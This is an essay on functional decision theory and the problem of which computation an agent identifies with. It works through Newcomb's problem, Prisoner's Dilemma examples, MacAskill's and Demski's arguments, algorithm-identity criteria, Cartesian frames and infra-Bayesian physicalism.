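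If she follows *causal decision theory*, she chooses the action with the best effects. She therefore defects, because her choice can't affect her twin's. If she follows *evidential decision theory*, she chooses the action that would be the best news. She therefore cooperates, because her cooperation is evidence that her twin cooperates too.

In functional decision theory, the value of an option $a$ is

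$$U(a) = \sum_{s} P\big(s \mid do(f = a)\big)\, u(a, s),$$

where $f$ is the output of the agent's decision function, $s$ is a possible state of the world and $u(a, s)$ is how good the outcome would be. The *do* stands for an intervention, as in a causal model, but here it sets the output of a mathematical function instead of a physical variable. Anything else that computes the function changes with it. This relation between processes that compute the same function is *subjunctive dependence*.

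In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take just that box. If her prediction depends on the agent's decision function, taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent should take only the opaque box. But suppose the predictor looks only at eye colour, because 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. Her prediction then doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, and the agent should take both.

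Soares and Levinstein say that a prediction can depend on the agent's decision function even if the predictor doesn't run a copy of the agent. In their example, Death finds people by consulting an appointment book that reliably lists where they will be, and the book's entries depend on that function. So the theory needs to explain which correlations count as dependence. Soares and Levinstein admit that they have no full account of this. They would need a theory of what would follow if a function had an output that it mathematically can't have, and a theory of when two algorithms are similar enough to vary together.

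### One game and three levels

Even without these complications, the theory's advice can depend on the level at which the agent identifies itself. Suppose an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent drawn at random from a large population. A player scores 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Everyone receives the same inputs. Five percent of the possible opponents are in the same physical state as the agent, 30% run the same program, and 60% compute the same input-output function. Each group includes the one before it.

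Whichever level the agent chooses, it supposes that everyone in that group will do what it does, and expects everyone else to cooperate half the time. If the group's share of the population is $c$, the two options are worth

$$U(\text{cooperate}) = 3c + 1.5(1 - c), \qquad U(\text{defect}) = c + 3(1 - c).$$

Cooperation is better only if $3.5c > 1.5$, so $c$ must exceed 3/7, or about 43%.

| The agent identifies with | Share of opponents | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
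|---|---|---|---|
| Its physical state | 5% | 1.575 | 2.9 |
| Its program | 30% | 1.95 | 2.4 |
| Its input-output function | 60% | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The theory recommends cooperation only if the agent's computation is identified in the coarsest way. The theory's name suggests that this identification is the right one, but Soares and Levinstein use the terms "decision function", "algorithm" and "procedure" almost interchangeably, even though two programs can compute the same function by different algorithms.

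An agent wouldn't learn whether to identify with its program or its function by observing how people play. An agent that identifies with its program defects, and so does everyone else who computes its function. It expected to score 2.4 on average but scores only 1.8. Suppose it learns from this that only 2/7 of the people who don't share its program cooperate. If it treats this figure as fixed, it now expects 1.8 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating, so it keeps defecting. Its prediction of 1.8 is correct, but an agent that identified with its function would cooperate and score 2.4.

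An agent can also choose too coarse a level. If it identified with everyone who happens to make the same choice in this game, including people who toss a coin, it would be counting coincidences as dependence, as if the eye-colour predictor's guess depended on the agent's function.

An agent who identifies with a computation that other people also run can also end up worse off, as Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory*. On his reading, an agent following functional decision theory considers what would happen if the theory recommended each option to everyone who follows it. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he might never have existed. He would much rather exist and be miserable, so the theory recommends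 having children. An agent who identified only with his own physical state would ignore his father's decision, not have children, and have a better life.

### MacAskill's argument

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't give definite advice even about exact simulations. We can set out his argument in five steps:

1. Functional decision theory tells an agent to consider how the world would differ if the algorithm it is running had a different output. Its advice therefore depends on which other processes run that algorithm.
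2. Which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs.
3. No fact about the process makes one interpretation the right one, so the choice is arbitrary.
4. There is therefore no fact about whether another process, such as a predictor's simulation, runs the agent's algorithm.
5. The theory's advice is therefore indeterminate. In Newcomb's problem, an agent should take one box under one interpretation of the simulation and both boxes under another.

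MacAskill supports the second and third steps with an example of two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, differs only in showing a minus sign whenever the ordinary one would not, and omitting it whenever the ordinary one would show it. If the sign means "negative" there too, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. But if the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different notation. MacAskill thinks that all we really have are two physical processes.

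A commenter on his essay replies that we don't need to decide whether the algorithms are the same, because the calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning we can match the states of one with those of the other. In Newcomb's problem, an agent might choose "one box" while its French simulation chooses "une boîte". The agent can pair these outputs and suppose they change together. It can ignore differences in weight or power consumption, unless the problem depends on them.

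This is a good answer to the calculator example, in which each display on one machine corresponds to exactly one display on the other. It doesn't help if an agent's decision circuit is the three-level XOR/OR device and its opponents use ordinary XOR and OR gates, because the agent can't match its states one to one with those of either gate. So the third step is plausible for at least some machines, though supporters of the implementation criteria discussed earlier would reject it.

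MacAskill also considers what would happen if defenders of functional decision theory adopted an account of physical computation. Most such accounts may allow many mappings from physical states to computational states. Suppose that part of the US economy happened to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm. When the agent supposed that its algorithm had a different output, it would also have to suppose that the economy was different. This could easily change the value of the options, although the economy is irrelevant to the choice.

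How serious this is depends on why the map fits. Chalmers's requirements exclude the map if somebody made it by labelling the economy's successive states after the fact, as Putnam did with the rock. But if the map fits because large banks use the agent's program to decide when to sell, the agent has a good reason to consider the economy, since the banks' programs will make the same decision as the agent. The difficult cases are in between, where a system has all the right parts and transitions by coincidence.

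### Demski's replies

In comments on the essay, Abram Demski accepts that indeterminacy is a big challenge for functional decision theory, but replies that theories of this kind are well defined in some simplified settings. One example is *modal updateless decision theory*, in which the agent reasons about what it can prove. The agent is deterministic, so it will take only one action, but other actions can still be possible in the sense used in provability logic, roughly that the agent can't prove it won't take them. This gives it a definite set of alternatives to compare.

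His other example is a one-player game, drawn as a tree of decisions and chance events. Whoever draws the tree groups together the points where the player has the same information, and the player must make the same choice at every point in a group. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulation, we can put the simulated choice and the real one in the same group. A policy of taking one box then earns $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for taking both. If we draw the prediction as a chance event instead, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more.

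As these examples show, theories of this kind can give definite answers once we know which decisions belong to the agent. But neither example answers MacAskill's question about when a physical process runs the agent's algorithm. In the tree example, the person who draws the tree has already decided whether to group the simulation with the real agent. In the provability setting, the agent is a mathematical object, so nobody has to find it in a physical world.

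Demski also points out that Bayesians already accept much indeterminacy, because they don't think each decision problem has one correct probability distribution. Perhaps the consequences of a different output are subjective in the same way. He grants that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. An important difference is that evidence can often correct a poor probability estimate, whereas the agent that identified with its program in the Prisoner's Dilemma defected even though it predicted everything correctly.

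Demski is more hopeful about learning. Suppose a robot repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself. The simulation's move always matches the robot's, so the robot may find it easier to infer that it directly controls the simulation than to work out that the two run on separate computers and don't affect each other. Ordinary methods for discovering causes might therefore lead it to the dependences that functional decision theory needs. But Demski warns that this would be an unprincipled accident and might not give good results.

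He also argues that we need facts about computation anyway, because anyone who thinks that a mind is a computation must believe that there is a fact about which computations a brain runs. On this view, whether an organism is suffering, for example, would depend on that fact. Hemmo and Shenker would agree that the view requires such a fact, but would conclude instead that mental states are physical states of the brain.

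Demski largely agrees with MacAskill about the US economy. He says that a successful account should not imply that very many physical processes run very many algorithms at once, and he considers this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding one. This substantial concession doesn't commit him to exactly one computation for each mechanism. An account that allowed only AND and OR for Shagrir's device would satisfy him on this point, but a robot still couldn't use it to decide which opponents to count as itself.

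### Similar algorithms and the twin paradox

In June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory* (Bentham's Newsletter, 2026) restated MacAskill's argument with more emphasis on algorithms that are similar but not identical. Predictors presumably don't run exact copies of people, so the post asks what a slightly different algorithm would have output if the agent's algorithm had output "take both", which is impossible when it in fact outputs "take one box". It asks the same question about a person's brother, and about Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two versions of Anthropic's language model. The post concludes that the theory yields no advice unless the predictor's copy is exact.

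An obvious solution is for the agent to ask how likely the other algorithm is to output "take both" if its own does, but this can make its choice depend on correlations that defenders of functional decision theory want it to ignore. Suppose that a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only for the gene. Learning that its own algorithm outputs "take one box" would give the agent reason to expect a full box, so it would take one box.

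Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't solve the problem, because an algorithm might check for the gene. According to Bentham's Newsletter, the theory needs a measure of similarity that ignores both the correlation between outputs and irrelevant resemblances, such as two people making similar jokes. The blogger doubts that any single measure could be right.

Demski suggested that dependence might come in degrees. Suppose a predictor relies on the fact that an agent is Scottish, and that as children 10% of Scots read a fairy tale that helps explain why they take both boxes. If the agent is one of them, supposing that it takes one box may mean supposing that the others who read the tale do too. Changing the choices of 10% of Scots might not be enough to affect the prediction. The example shows how partial dependence could work, but someone still has to decide which shared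 influences to include.

Schwarz objects to having an agent suppose that the theory's function outputs something it doesn't. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by that standard the supposition implies both that the opaque box contains a million dollars and that it contains nothing. He asks why an agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which could be true. But agents can belong to the same kind because they share a physical state, a program or a function, so the agent still has to choose among these levels.

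The blogger also presents a paradox. An agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin who has been psychologically identical to it until now, and the twin defects. The agent should therefore defect too. But if it defects, they are running the same algorithm, so it should cooperate. If it cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so it should defect. One could object that an agent that bases its choice on its twin's can't be running the same algorithm as its twin. To avoid this objection, the blogger asks what the agent has most objective reason to do given all the facts, not what is best given what it knows.

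The paradox arises from letting the agent's choice determine whether the algorithms are the same. If sameness means running the same program, it doesn't depend on the choice, and the advice doesn't reverse itself. Suppose the agent and its twin run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. They must then make the same choice, so when the agent supposes that the program outputs "cooperate", it has to suppose that both of them cooperate. "Cooperate" is the better output, even if the program actually outputs "defect". If their programs differ and nothing else links their choices, the agent should treat its twin's defection as fixed and defect.

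But the paradox is harder to avoid for an agent that identifies with its input-output function, which is the identification that recommends cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This identification is the hardest to check because two functions are the same only if they agree on every input, including the present one, for which the agent hasn't yet chosen an output. However often the agent has agreed with its twin in the past, it can't be sure that they share a function until it decides.

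An agent might be able to ask only what it can prove about others from an assumption about its own output, without deciding whether they run the same computation. Suppose its twin's program is identical except that 0 and 1 have exchanged meanings throughout. The agent can prove that this change of notation doesn't affect what the program does, so if it assumes that its own program cooperates, it can infer that its twin cooperates. It can't infer anything similar about a gene. But such proofs may not cover a twin that is only approximately the same, and the agent must already have a correct description of its own program.

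Several replies try to change what we expect of functional decision theory. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) grants that the theory may have problems with its definitions, but proposes well-defined variants that would achieve its aims. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) attributes the dispute to the two sides asking different questions. MacAskill had made a similar point. Causal and evidential decision theory assess individual acts, whereas supporters of functional decision theory often seem to ask which decision procedure would be best to have.

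A designer choosing which program to install in an agent doesn't need to compare algorithms, only to ask what her choice causes. As another commenter on MacAskill's essay explains, choosing a program that takes one box causes both the agent to take one box and a simulator of the agent to predict this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose she controls the 30% of players who run the agent's program, and nobody else's behaviour depends on her choice. If she makes them cooperate rather than defect, each scores 2 points more against another player in that group, but at least 1 point less against anyone else. Since 0.3 × 2 is less than 0.7 × 1, she should make them defect.

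### What "the same algorithm" means

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that there is no single correct definition of when two programs express the same algorithm. We have so far assumed that this is clear. Computing the same function is not enough, since a fast method and an exhaustive search can do that, but requiring identical programs is too strict, because adding a comment would then change the algorithm. The logician Richard Shore had asked for a precise relation stricter than the first and looser than the second.

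One example is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 34 and 12, the usual textbook version divides 34 by 12, leaving a remainder of 10, and then divides 12 by 10, leaving 2. Since 2 divides 10, the answer is 2. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger and takes seven subtractions. A third version uses the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. Since 34 is 2 away from 36, it reaches the answer in one step.

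People call all three "the Euclidean algorithm", although someone who can subtract but not divide can use only one of them. Looking at a lower level doesn't help. On a simple machine that represents numbers as rows of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the first two versions can become the same program.

Blass and colleagues conclude that different purposes require different notions of when two algorithms are the same. Suppose one program produces a long string and another uses it. We can store the whole string, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or recompute each character when it is needed, which saves memory but takes longer. Someone with a small device would regard these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of time and memory might call the difference a detail.

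Even for one person with one purpose, a first program may count as the same algorithm as a second, and the second as the same as a third, without the first counting as the same as the third. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by inserting one paper at a time into its place, and then merging the piles in pairs. This method is mergesort if each pile holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single pile holds them all. Changing the size of the piles slightly hardly seems to produce a new algorithm, but enough slight changes turn mergesort into insertion sort, which most people regard as a different algorithm.

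If an agent faces opponents whose programs form a chain like this, where it stops counting them as itself could determine whether the share it counts exceeds 3/7 of the population, and so whether it cooperates. MacAskill objects that tiny physical changes shouldn't make such a difference to what is rational. Demski replies that any theory that picks the best option can switch suddenly when two options are nearly equal. This explains why a small change in the correlated share can change the agent's action, but not why the agent should draw the line at one point in the chain rather than another.

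*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) formally defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps a program goes through. Two programs express the same algorithm if they have the same set of traces, even if their text differs. This definition is precise, but it fixes one level of detail and doesn't show that an agent should use the same level.

Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. He considers transformations that can take any program as input and always return one that computes the same function. A chain of these may lead from one program to another. The distance between the programs is the complexity of the hardest step in the easiest such chain. Up to a constant, it satisfies

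$$d(i, k) \le \max\big(d(i, j),\, d(j, k)\big),$$

so many small steps never add up to a large distance. For a stack of a given size, mergesort and insertion sort should therefore come out close together, since one simple change, repeated often enough, turns one into the other. If we choose a maximum distance, we can sort programs into groups without the problem of the exam papers, though the maximum is still our choice.

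An agent couldn't use this measure in general. Doubrovinski proves that the distance between programs for the same function has no upper limit. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate this distance even roughly. The measure also applies only to programs that compute exactly the same function, so it doesn't cover approximate copies.

These difficulties matter most to an agent that identifies with its algorithm. If it identifies instead with the function it computes, "the same computation" has a precise definition once the meanings of the inputs and outputs are fixed. But no general method can determine whether two programs meet this definition.

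### A boundary around all the instances

In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth tries to avoid asking which algorithm an agent runs. If two instances of an agent have the same source code, the same environment and full knowledge of the setup, then under functional decision theory each should act as if it were choosing for both. Wentworth thinks we may be able to reach a similar conclusion by asking where we can draw the agent's boundary.

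Calling a piece of running code an agent is an abstraction. We keep the fact that its output maximises some objective, given its inputs, and discard the loops, function calls and arithmetic that produce the output. Wentworth's condition requires the details we discard to be independent of those outside the boundary we draw. If we draw it around only one of two instances, they aren't independent, because the other instance calculates its output in exactly the same way. If we draw it around both instances and their shared source code, the correlated details are all inside. The whole must still maximise some objective, so drawing a boundary around copies of an arbitrary program doesn't make them an agent.

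This approach partly avoids the problem of labels. Two devices from one factory have correlated internal details whether we call them AND gates or OR gates, so we can discover the correlation without choosing a labelling. We still need a labelling to say what the devices maximise.

It also gives an agent a reason to randomise. If the two instances make some of their choices with independent coin tosses, fewer of their details are correlated, and a boundary around one of them may become valid.

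Wentworth admits two large gaps. One is that it isn't clear why an agent should care that a boundary around one instance gives wrong answers about correlations between the two instances' calculations. The outcome of a game depends only on what the instances do, not on how they calculate it. He suggests that an agent must treat its own input-output behaviour as unknown while it is deciding, so it could infer from the correlation between the calculations that the behaviour is correlated too. He calls this explanation hand-wavy and would prefer one that doesn't depend so early on a theory of uncertainty about logical facts.

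The example itself has a related difficulty. The correlation exists only if we treat the code's structure as a variable. But both agents know the full set-up, including the code, so they can't learn anything new about one instance's code from the other's. They are uncertain only about what the code will output, and Wentworth hoped to leave that kind of uncertainty until later.

The other gap concerns two agents that compute the same function by coincidence, perhaps because they evolved separately under similar conditions. Their internal details may be unrelated, so Wentworth's condition allows a separate boundary around each. He defers to Demski's argument that decision theory should deal with agents whose behaviour is correlated for a reason, and not necessarily with every pair of agents that happen to have the same code.

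In the Prisoner's Dilemma with three levels, the boundary would include the 30% of opponents who run the agent's program, if they all got it from the same source. Another 30% compute the same function with different programs. If they developed those programs independently, the boundary leaves them out and the agent should defect. But some of the programs may be translations of the agent's program into other languages, which would make their calculations correlated with its own. If more than about 13% of all opponents run such translations, the correlated share exceeds 3/7 and the agent should cooperate.

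## Whether an agent can consistently treat itself as several computations

An agent that fits several valid descriptions has alternatives to picking one. It could take itself to be a more detailed computation that contains them all. It could count itself as all of them and make a single choice, or admit that it doesn't know which one it is. It could also drop the question of which computation it is and compare ways of behaving. We can test all of these in a small game.

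Suppose an agent can choose any of the same three output levels as Shagrir's device. Two machines read its output. The AND machine counts only High as 1, and pays 10 if it reads 1. The OR machine counts Medium and High as 1, and pays 8 if it reads 0.

| Output | AND reading | OR reading | AND machine pays | OR machine pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
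| High | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

### Identifying with one reading

An agent that identifies with AND alone chooses its AND reading and treats the OR machine as part of its surroundings. If it holds the OR reading fixed at 0, it expects to receive 10 + 8 = 18 by setting AND to 1, so it outputs High, but it receives only 10. An agent that identifies with OR alone and holds the AND reading fixed at 1 also expects 18, but by setting OR to 0, so it outputs Low and receives only 8. Both agents assume that AND can read 1 while OR reads 0, but no voltage produces that combination.

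The AND agent still makes the best choice here, although it would overpay for a chance to play. But suppose the OR machine pays 12 instead of 8, so that Low is the best output. The AND agent now compares 22 for AND 1 with 12 for AND 0, and still outputs High. After a few rounds it may notice that the OR machine always reads 1, hold that reading fixed at 1 instead of 0, and correctly predict a total of 10. It will still choose High every time, so it will never observe that Low pays 12.

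Functional decision theory comes nearest to this position, because under it an agent supposes that its one decision function has a different output and need not hold the OR machine fixed. The agent can work out that AND 1 means High and that the OR machine reads High as 1, but it can't tell what the OR machine will read if it chooses AND 0, which could mean Low or Medium. If the agent's circuits produce each half the time, AND 0 is worth 6 when the OR machine pays 12, and the agent again prefers High. It can't choose Low specifically, because its description of itself has no separate option for Low.

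### Taking the most detailed description

The agent avoids all these mistakes if it identifies with the common refinement of AND and OR, which is the three-level table. It then has three options with the correct totals, and picks the one with the largest total whatever the machines pay. Dewhurst's and Coelho Mollo's accounts of computation support this choice, as does Piccinini's idea of a maximal task. Such a refinement always exists for deterministic descriptions.

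Refining its description helped the agent see its own options, but it also means the agent recognises fewer other instances of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a random opponent, an agent that follows functional decision theory should cooperate only if more than 3/7 of its opponents share its computation. Suppose that half of them end in ordinary AND gates, another 5% end in three-level devices, and a reading of 1 means "cooperate". If the agent identifies with AND, the share is 55% and it cooperates, but if it identifies with the three-level table, the share is 5% and it defects.

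A very detailed self-description can also make it hard to consider alternatives at all. Demski and Garrabrant explain why in an instalment of *Embedded Agency* on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent that only wants money has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If it knows its own program well enough to know that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is 0. To find the expected result $B$ of taking the five, $A$, it calculates

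$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0},$$

which is undefined.

An agent that chooses by searching for proofs can end up taking the smaller of two amounts of money. Suppose it takes the five if it proves that the five leads to more money than the ten, and otherwise takes the ten. Consider the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent could prove this, it would take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, whenever we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, we can prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the five.

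One remedy is to make the agent take unlikely actions at random, so that it is never sure what it will do and can learn from the results. But Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read his source code. Stealing might benefit him as a rare random act, because the interviewer couldn't predict it or might not think it worth punishing. It would be a bad regular policy, because the interviewer would foresee it. The results of random acts can therefore mislead the agent about what would happen if it chose the same acts deliberately.

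### Open options in a determined system

In a 2014 paper on free will, the philosopher Christian List argued that we should look for an agent's options at the level at which we describe agents. Many physical states correspond to one agential state, such as "deciding between tea and coffee". In his account, an action is possible for an agent if at least one physical history consistent with the agent's present agential state leads to it. So several actions can be open to the agent even if each exact physical state has only one possible next state.

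The one-digit counter behaves like this under its low/high description. At the detailed level, each digit has only one successor, but a low reading (0 to 4) can be followed by either low or high, so two futures are open at the coarse level.

The main objection is that this openness is just ignorance. If the digit is 4, the next reading will be high, and leaving the digit out of our description doesn't give the counter the power to do otherwise. List replies that agents and their options belong to the higher level, and that if our best explanations of what people do require options, we should accept that options are real. This distinguishes people from counters, which nobody needs to explain as agents. But the low/high description has open futures for the same reason that it fails the commuting test, which is that it leaves out something that affects what happens next. So List's options exist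 only relative to a description that leaves out such details, and an agent with two such descriptions has two sets of options.

In the game, AND 0 and AND 1 are both open under one description, and OR 0 and OR 1 are both open under the other. The expected 18 comes from assuming that the agent can therefore combine any AND option with any OR option, which doesn't follow.

A commenter on *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* attributes the conflict between determinism and free will to a change of viewpoint. Decision theory assumes a "you" who has options, whereas physics, as people usually understand it, describes the world from nobody's point of view. The commenter suspects that the two may be compatible only if physics also refers to someone's observations and actions.

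### Control in a coarser world

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides mathematics for comparing an agent's options under different descriptions. A *Cartesian frame*, written $(A, E, \cdot)$, consists of the acts $A$ available to the agent, the possible states $E$ of its environment, and the world $a \cdot e$ that results from each act $a$ and state $e$. We can write it as a table with a row for each act, a column for each state, and the resulting world in each cell. The frame is called Cartesian because it separates the agent from its environment and assumes that the agent can freely choose a row.

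Suppose the agent's power supply sometimes sags, and that this lowers a Medium or High output by one level:

| Chosen level | Steady supply | Sagging supply |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low |
| Medium | Medium | Low |
| High | High | Medium |

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* defines an agent's *controllables* as the sets of possible worlds that it can both ensure and prevent. Here the agent controls whether the OR reading is 1, because it can ensure this by choosing High and prevent it by choosing Low. It doesn't control whether the AND reading is 1, because High becomes Medium when the supply sags.

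We coarsen a frame by choosing a map $p$ from detailed worlds to coarser ones and replacing each entry $a \cdot e$ with $p(a \cdot e)$. If we keep only the AND readings, the rows for Low and Medium both become 0, 0. Garrabrant and colleagues treat acts with identical rows as one act, so the agent has two acts left, and neither guarantees a 1. If we keep only the OR readings, the rows are 0, 0 for Low, 1, 0 for Medium and 1, 1 for High, so all three acts remain. The same mechanism therefore has full control of its OR reading but no control of its AND reading.

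An agent that plans in a coarse world may also choose badly. Garrabrant and colleagues connect this difficulty with Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds. Savage distinguished the small world in which someone frames a decision from the larger one that includes everything relevant. The best act in the small world is not guaranteed to be best in the larger one. In the game where the OR machine pays 12, for example, High is the best act in a world that contains only AND readings and the AND machine's payments, but Low is the best act overall.

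The framework also makes precise the idea that AND is only part of the agent. A *subagent* can be the same agent after it has committed itself to fewer options, or it can be like one member of a team, whose result depends on its teammates as well. We can split the agent in the original game, with a steady supply, into a team of this kind. One member chooses the AND reading, and the other chooses whether a reading of 0 will be Low or Medium:

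| | Teammate picks Low for 0 | Teammate picks Medium for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| AND 0 | 8 | 0 |
| AND 1 | 10 | 10 |

The first member sees the correct totals, which do not include 18. But we can't treat the AND reading and the OR reading as the choices of two teammates, because a team's options include every combination of its members' options. Two members with two options each would have four joint choices, and no output of the device is 1 under the AND reading and 0 under the OR reading.

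Garrabrant and colleagues' framework doesn't yet include probabilities, so it can't express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. It also doesn't determine which frame fits a physical system, so someone has to divide the world into agent and environment before the calculation starts. Demski and Garrabrant regard that division as most of the work.

### Being all of them and making one choice

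An agent could accept that it computes AND, OR and the three-level table, and that a single physical choice sets the output of all of them. It would then consider only combinations of readings that can occur, and choose High. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf give an example of the kind this position needs, a plankton that computes both AND and OR when both functions helped it to survive. Wentworth's proposal is close to this position, because he draws one boundary around all the instances of an agent. Demski and Garrabrant mention another close idea, that an agent has full "logical control" of its exact copies and much less of systems that only resemble it, but they don't know how the lesser degrees of control would work.

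This works in the game because all the descriptions agree about how much each output pays, but they may disagree about other things. After three heads and one tail, the coin-counting machine of Virgo and colleagues gives another head a probability of about 0.67 under one consistent interpretation and 0.6 under the other. Suppose somebody offers it a ticket for 0.63 that pays 1 if the next toss is heads. Buying the ticket has an expected gain of nearly 0.04 under the first interpretation and an expected loss of 0.03 under the second. A machine that is both reasoners can't follow both sets of beliefs. It could average them, but nothing in its workings determines the weights.

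Wentworth hopes to avoid some questions about what an agent should do by asking instead when it is valid to describe a system as maximising something. Suppose a device always outputs High. We can describe it as choosing the AND reading that maximises its total payment if the OR machine pays less than 10, but not if it pays more. On this approach, whether a system is an agent depends on which descriptions of it hold in which circumstances. The approach provides a clear test for each description, but no way for a system with several valid descriptions to weigh the conflicting beliefs they attribute to it.

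### Which computations are running

The agent also needs to know which computations it is running. If it accepts Putnam's liberal standard for what counts as running a computation, it must conclude that it is running every computation at once. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose a formal rule for working out which computations the physical universe runs.

Their rule starts from a finite set $\Gamma$ of "computational universes". Each member of $\Gamma$ gives an answer to every computation under discussion, and may give wrong ones. One member might have 7 × 9 = 63 and another 7 × 9 = 42. For any history of the physical world, let $\alpha$ be the set of members of $\Gamma$ that are consistent with it. A program is running if its answer is the same throughout $\alpha$:

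$$r(\gamma) = r(\gamma') \quad \text{for all } \gamma, \gamma' \text{ in } \alpha,$$

where $r(\gamma)$ is the program's answer in $\gamma$. The idea is that if a calculator shows the answer to 7 × 9, its display would have been different if the answer had been different. If nothing in the world depends on the answer, then nothing is calculating it.

The *bridge transform* turns beliefs about how physics and the answers are related into beliefs about $\alpha$. In simple cases, it allows a set $\alpha$ for a physical history only if every member of $\alpha$ is compatible with that history. Suppose a screen shows the answer to a program, which is 1 or 2. If the screen shows 1, $\alpha$ can't include the universe in which the answer is 2, so the program is running. If the screen is blank whatever the answer is, $\alpha$ can include both universes.

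We can apply this to Shagrir's device. Let the members of $\Gamma$ be the possible pairs of answers to the AND and OR computations, which are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and suppose they produce Low, Medium and High outputs respectively. A Medium output is consistent only with (0, 1), which fixes both answers, so the device is running both AND and OR. If the device could show only "High" or "not High", then "not High" would be consistent with both (0, 0) and (0, 1). This would fix the AND answer at 0 but leave the OR answer open, so only AND would be running. The rule thus accepts several computations without accepting all of them. But we had to assume how voltages depend on the answers to AND and OR, and this assumption serves as a labelling.

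The main difficulty is a property called *monotonicity*. In the original version, if the bridge transform accepts a set $\alpha$, it also accepts every smaller set that still contains the correct universe. In particular, it accepts the set with only that one member, according to which every program is running. Even the blank screen doesn't rule out that the program runs. An infra-Bayesian agent guards against the worst of a set of probability distributions, so if it wants a painful computation not to happen, then whatever it does, it has to allow for the case where that computation runs anyway. One of the authors reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after it appeared, called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection, and said that every known solution required accepting something strange.

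*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this property with a *conservative* bridge transform. Roughly, it starts from the largest acceptable sets $\alpha$ and drops the smaller ones that the old version allowed automatically. For the blank screen, it keeps the set with both answers, so the program doesn't count as running.

The new version has its own odd feature. If an agent has no information about a program's answer or its relation to physics, the conservative transform implies that the program definitely isn't running. If the agent then narrows its beliefs to "the answer is 1", without learning anything new about the physical world, the transform implies that the program is running. Narrowing beliefs shouldn't create new possibilities, and the original transform didn't have this problem. The theory also still lacks an account of how such an agent would learn, including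 *regret bounds*, which limit how much worse it does than it could have done. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this the biggest remaining hole.

A selfish agent with several copies has to decide how to count them, even if it has a correct list of running computations. Under the original theory, it could care only about its best-off copy. The new version allows many other rules, so the choice now depends on what the agent values.

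### Being unsure which one you are

An agent might instead treat its identity as an unknown fact and assign probabilities to the candidates. Stoica reasons in this way when he assumes that you are equally likely to be any of the minds your brain implements. In the game, let $p$ be the agent's probability that it is the AND computation, and $1 - p$ its probability that it is OR. Under each hypothesis, it holds the other machine's reading fixed. If it is AND, choosing High over Low gains 10. If it is OR, the same choice loses 8. So it chooses High only if

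$$10p > 8(1 - p), \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

With even odds the agent chooses correctly, because it gives the two machines equal weight. With $p = 0.4$ it chooses Low and gets 8 instead of 10. It can't improve $p$ by gathering evidence, because the device satisfies both descriptions equally well whatever it does. The agent has treated two true descriptions as rival hypotheses, but both machines will respond to its output whichever one it thinks it is.

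Assigning equal probabilities doesn't reliably help, because the result depends on how the agent lists the candidates. Each labelling has a second version, with the symbols 0 and 1 swapped. If the agent counts both versions of the OR labelling but only one of the AND labelling, then $p$ is ⅓ and it chooses Low.

*Functionalism and the Number of Minds* (Pruss, 2004) argues that functionalism has a similar problem counting minds. Suppose the universe contains one mind, $A$, made of parts that have inputs, outputs and states. Somebody makes a duplicate, $A^*$, far away. There should now be two minds. But we can pair each part of $A$ with its counterpart in $A^*$ and treat the pair as a single part. The pair is in a particular state when both halves are in that state. If the halves ever differ, we class the pair as broken and the whole system as dead. The system of pairs has the same organisation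 and history as $A$, so if having a mind depends only on organisation, there are now three minds.

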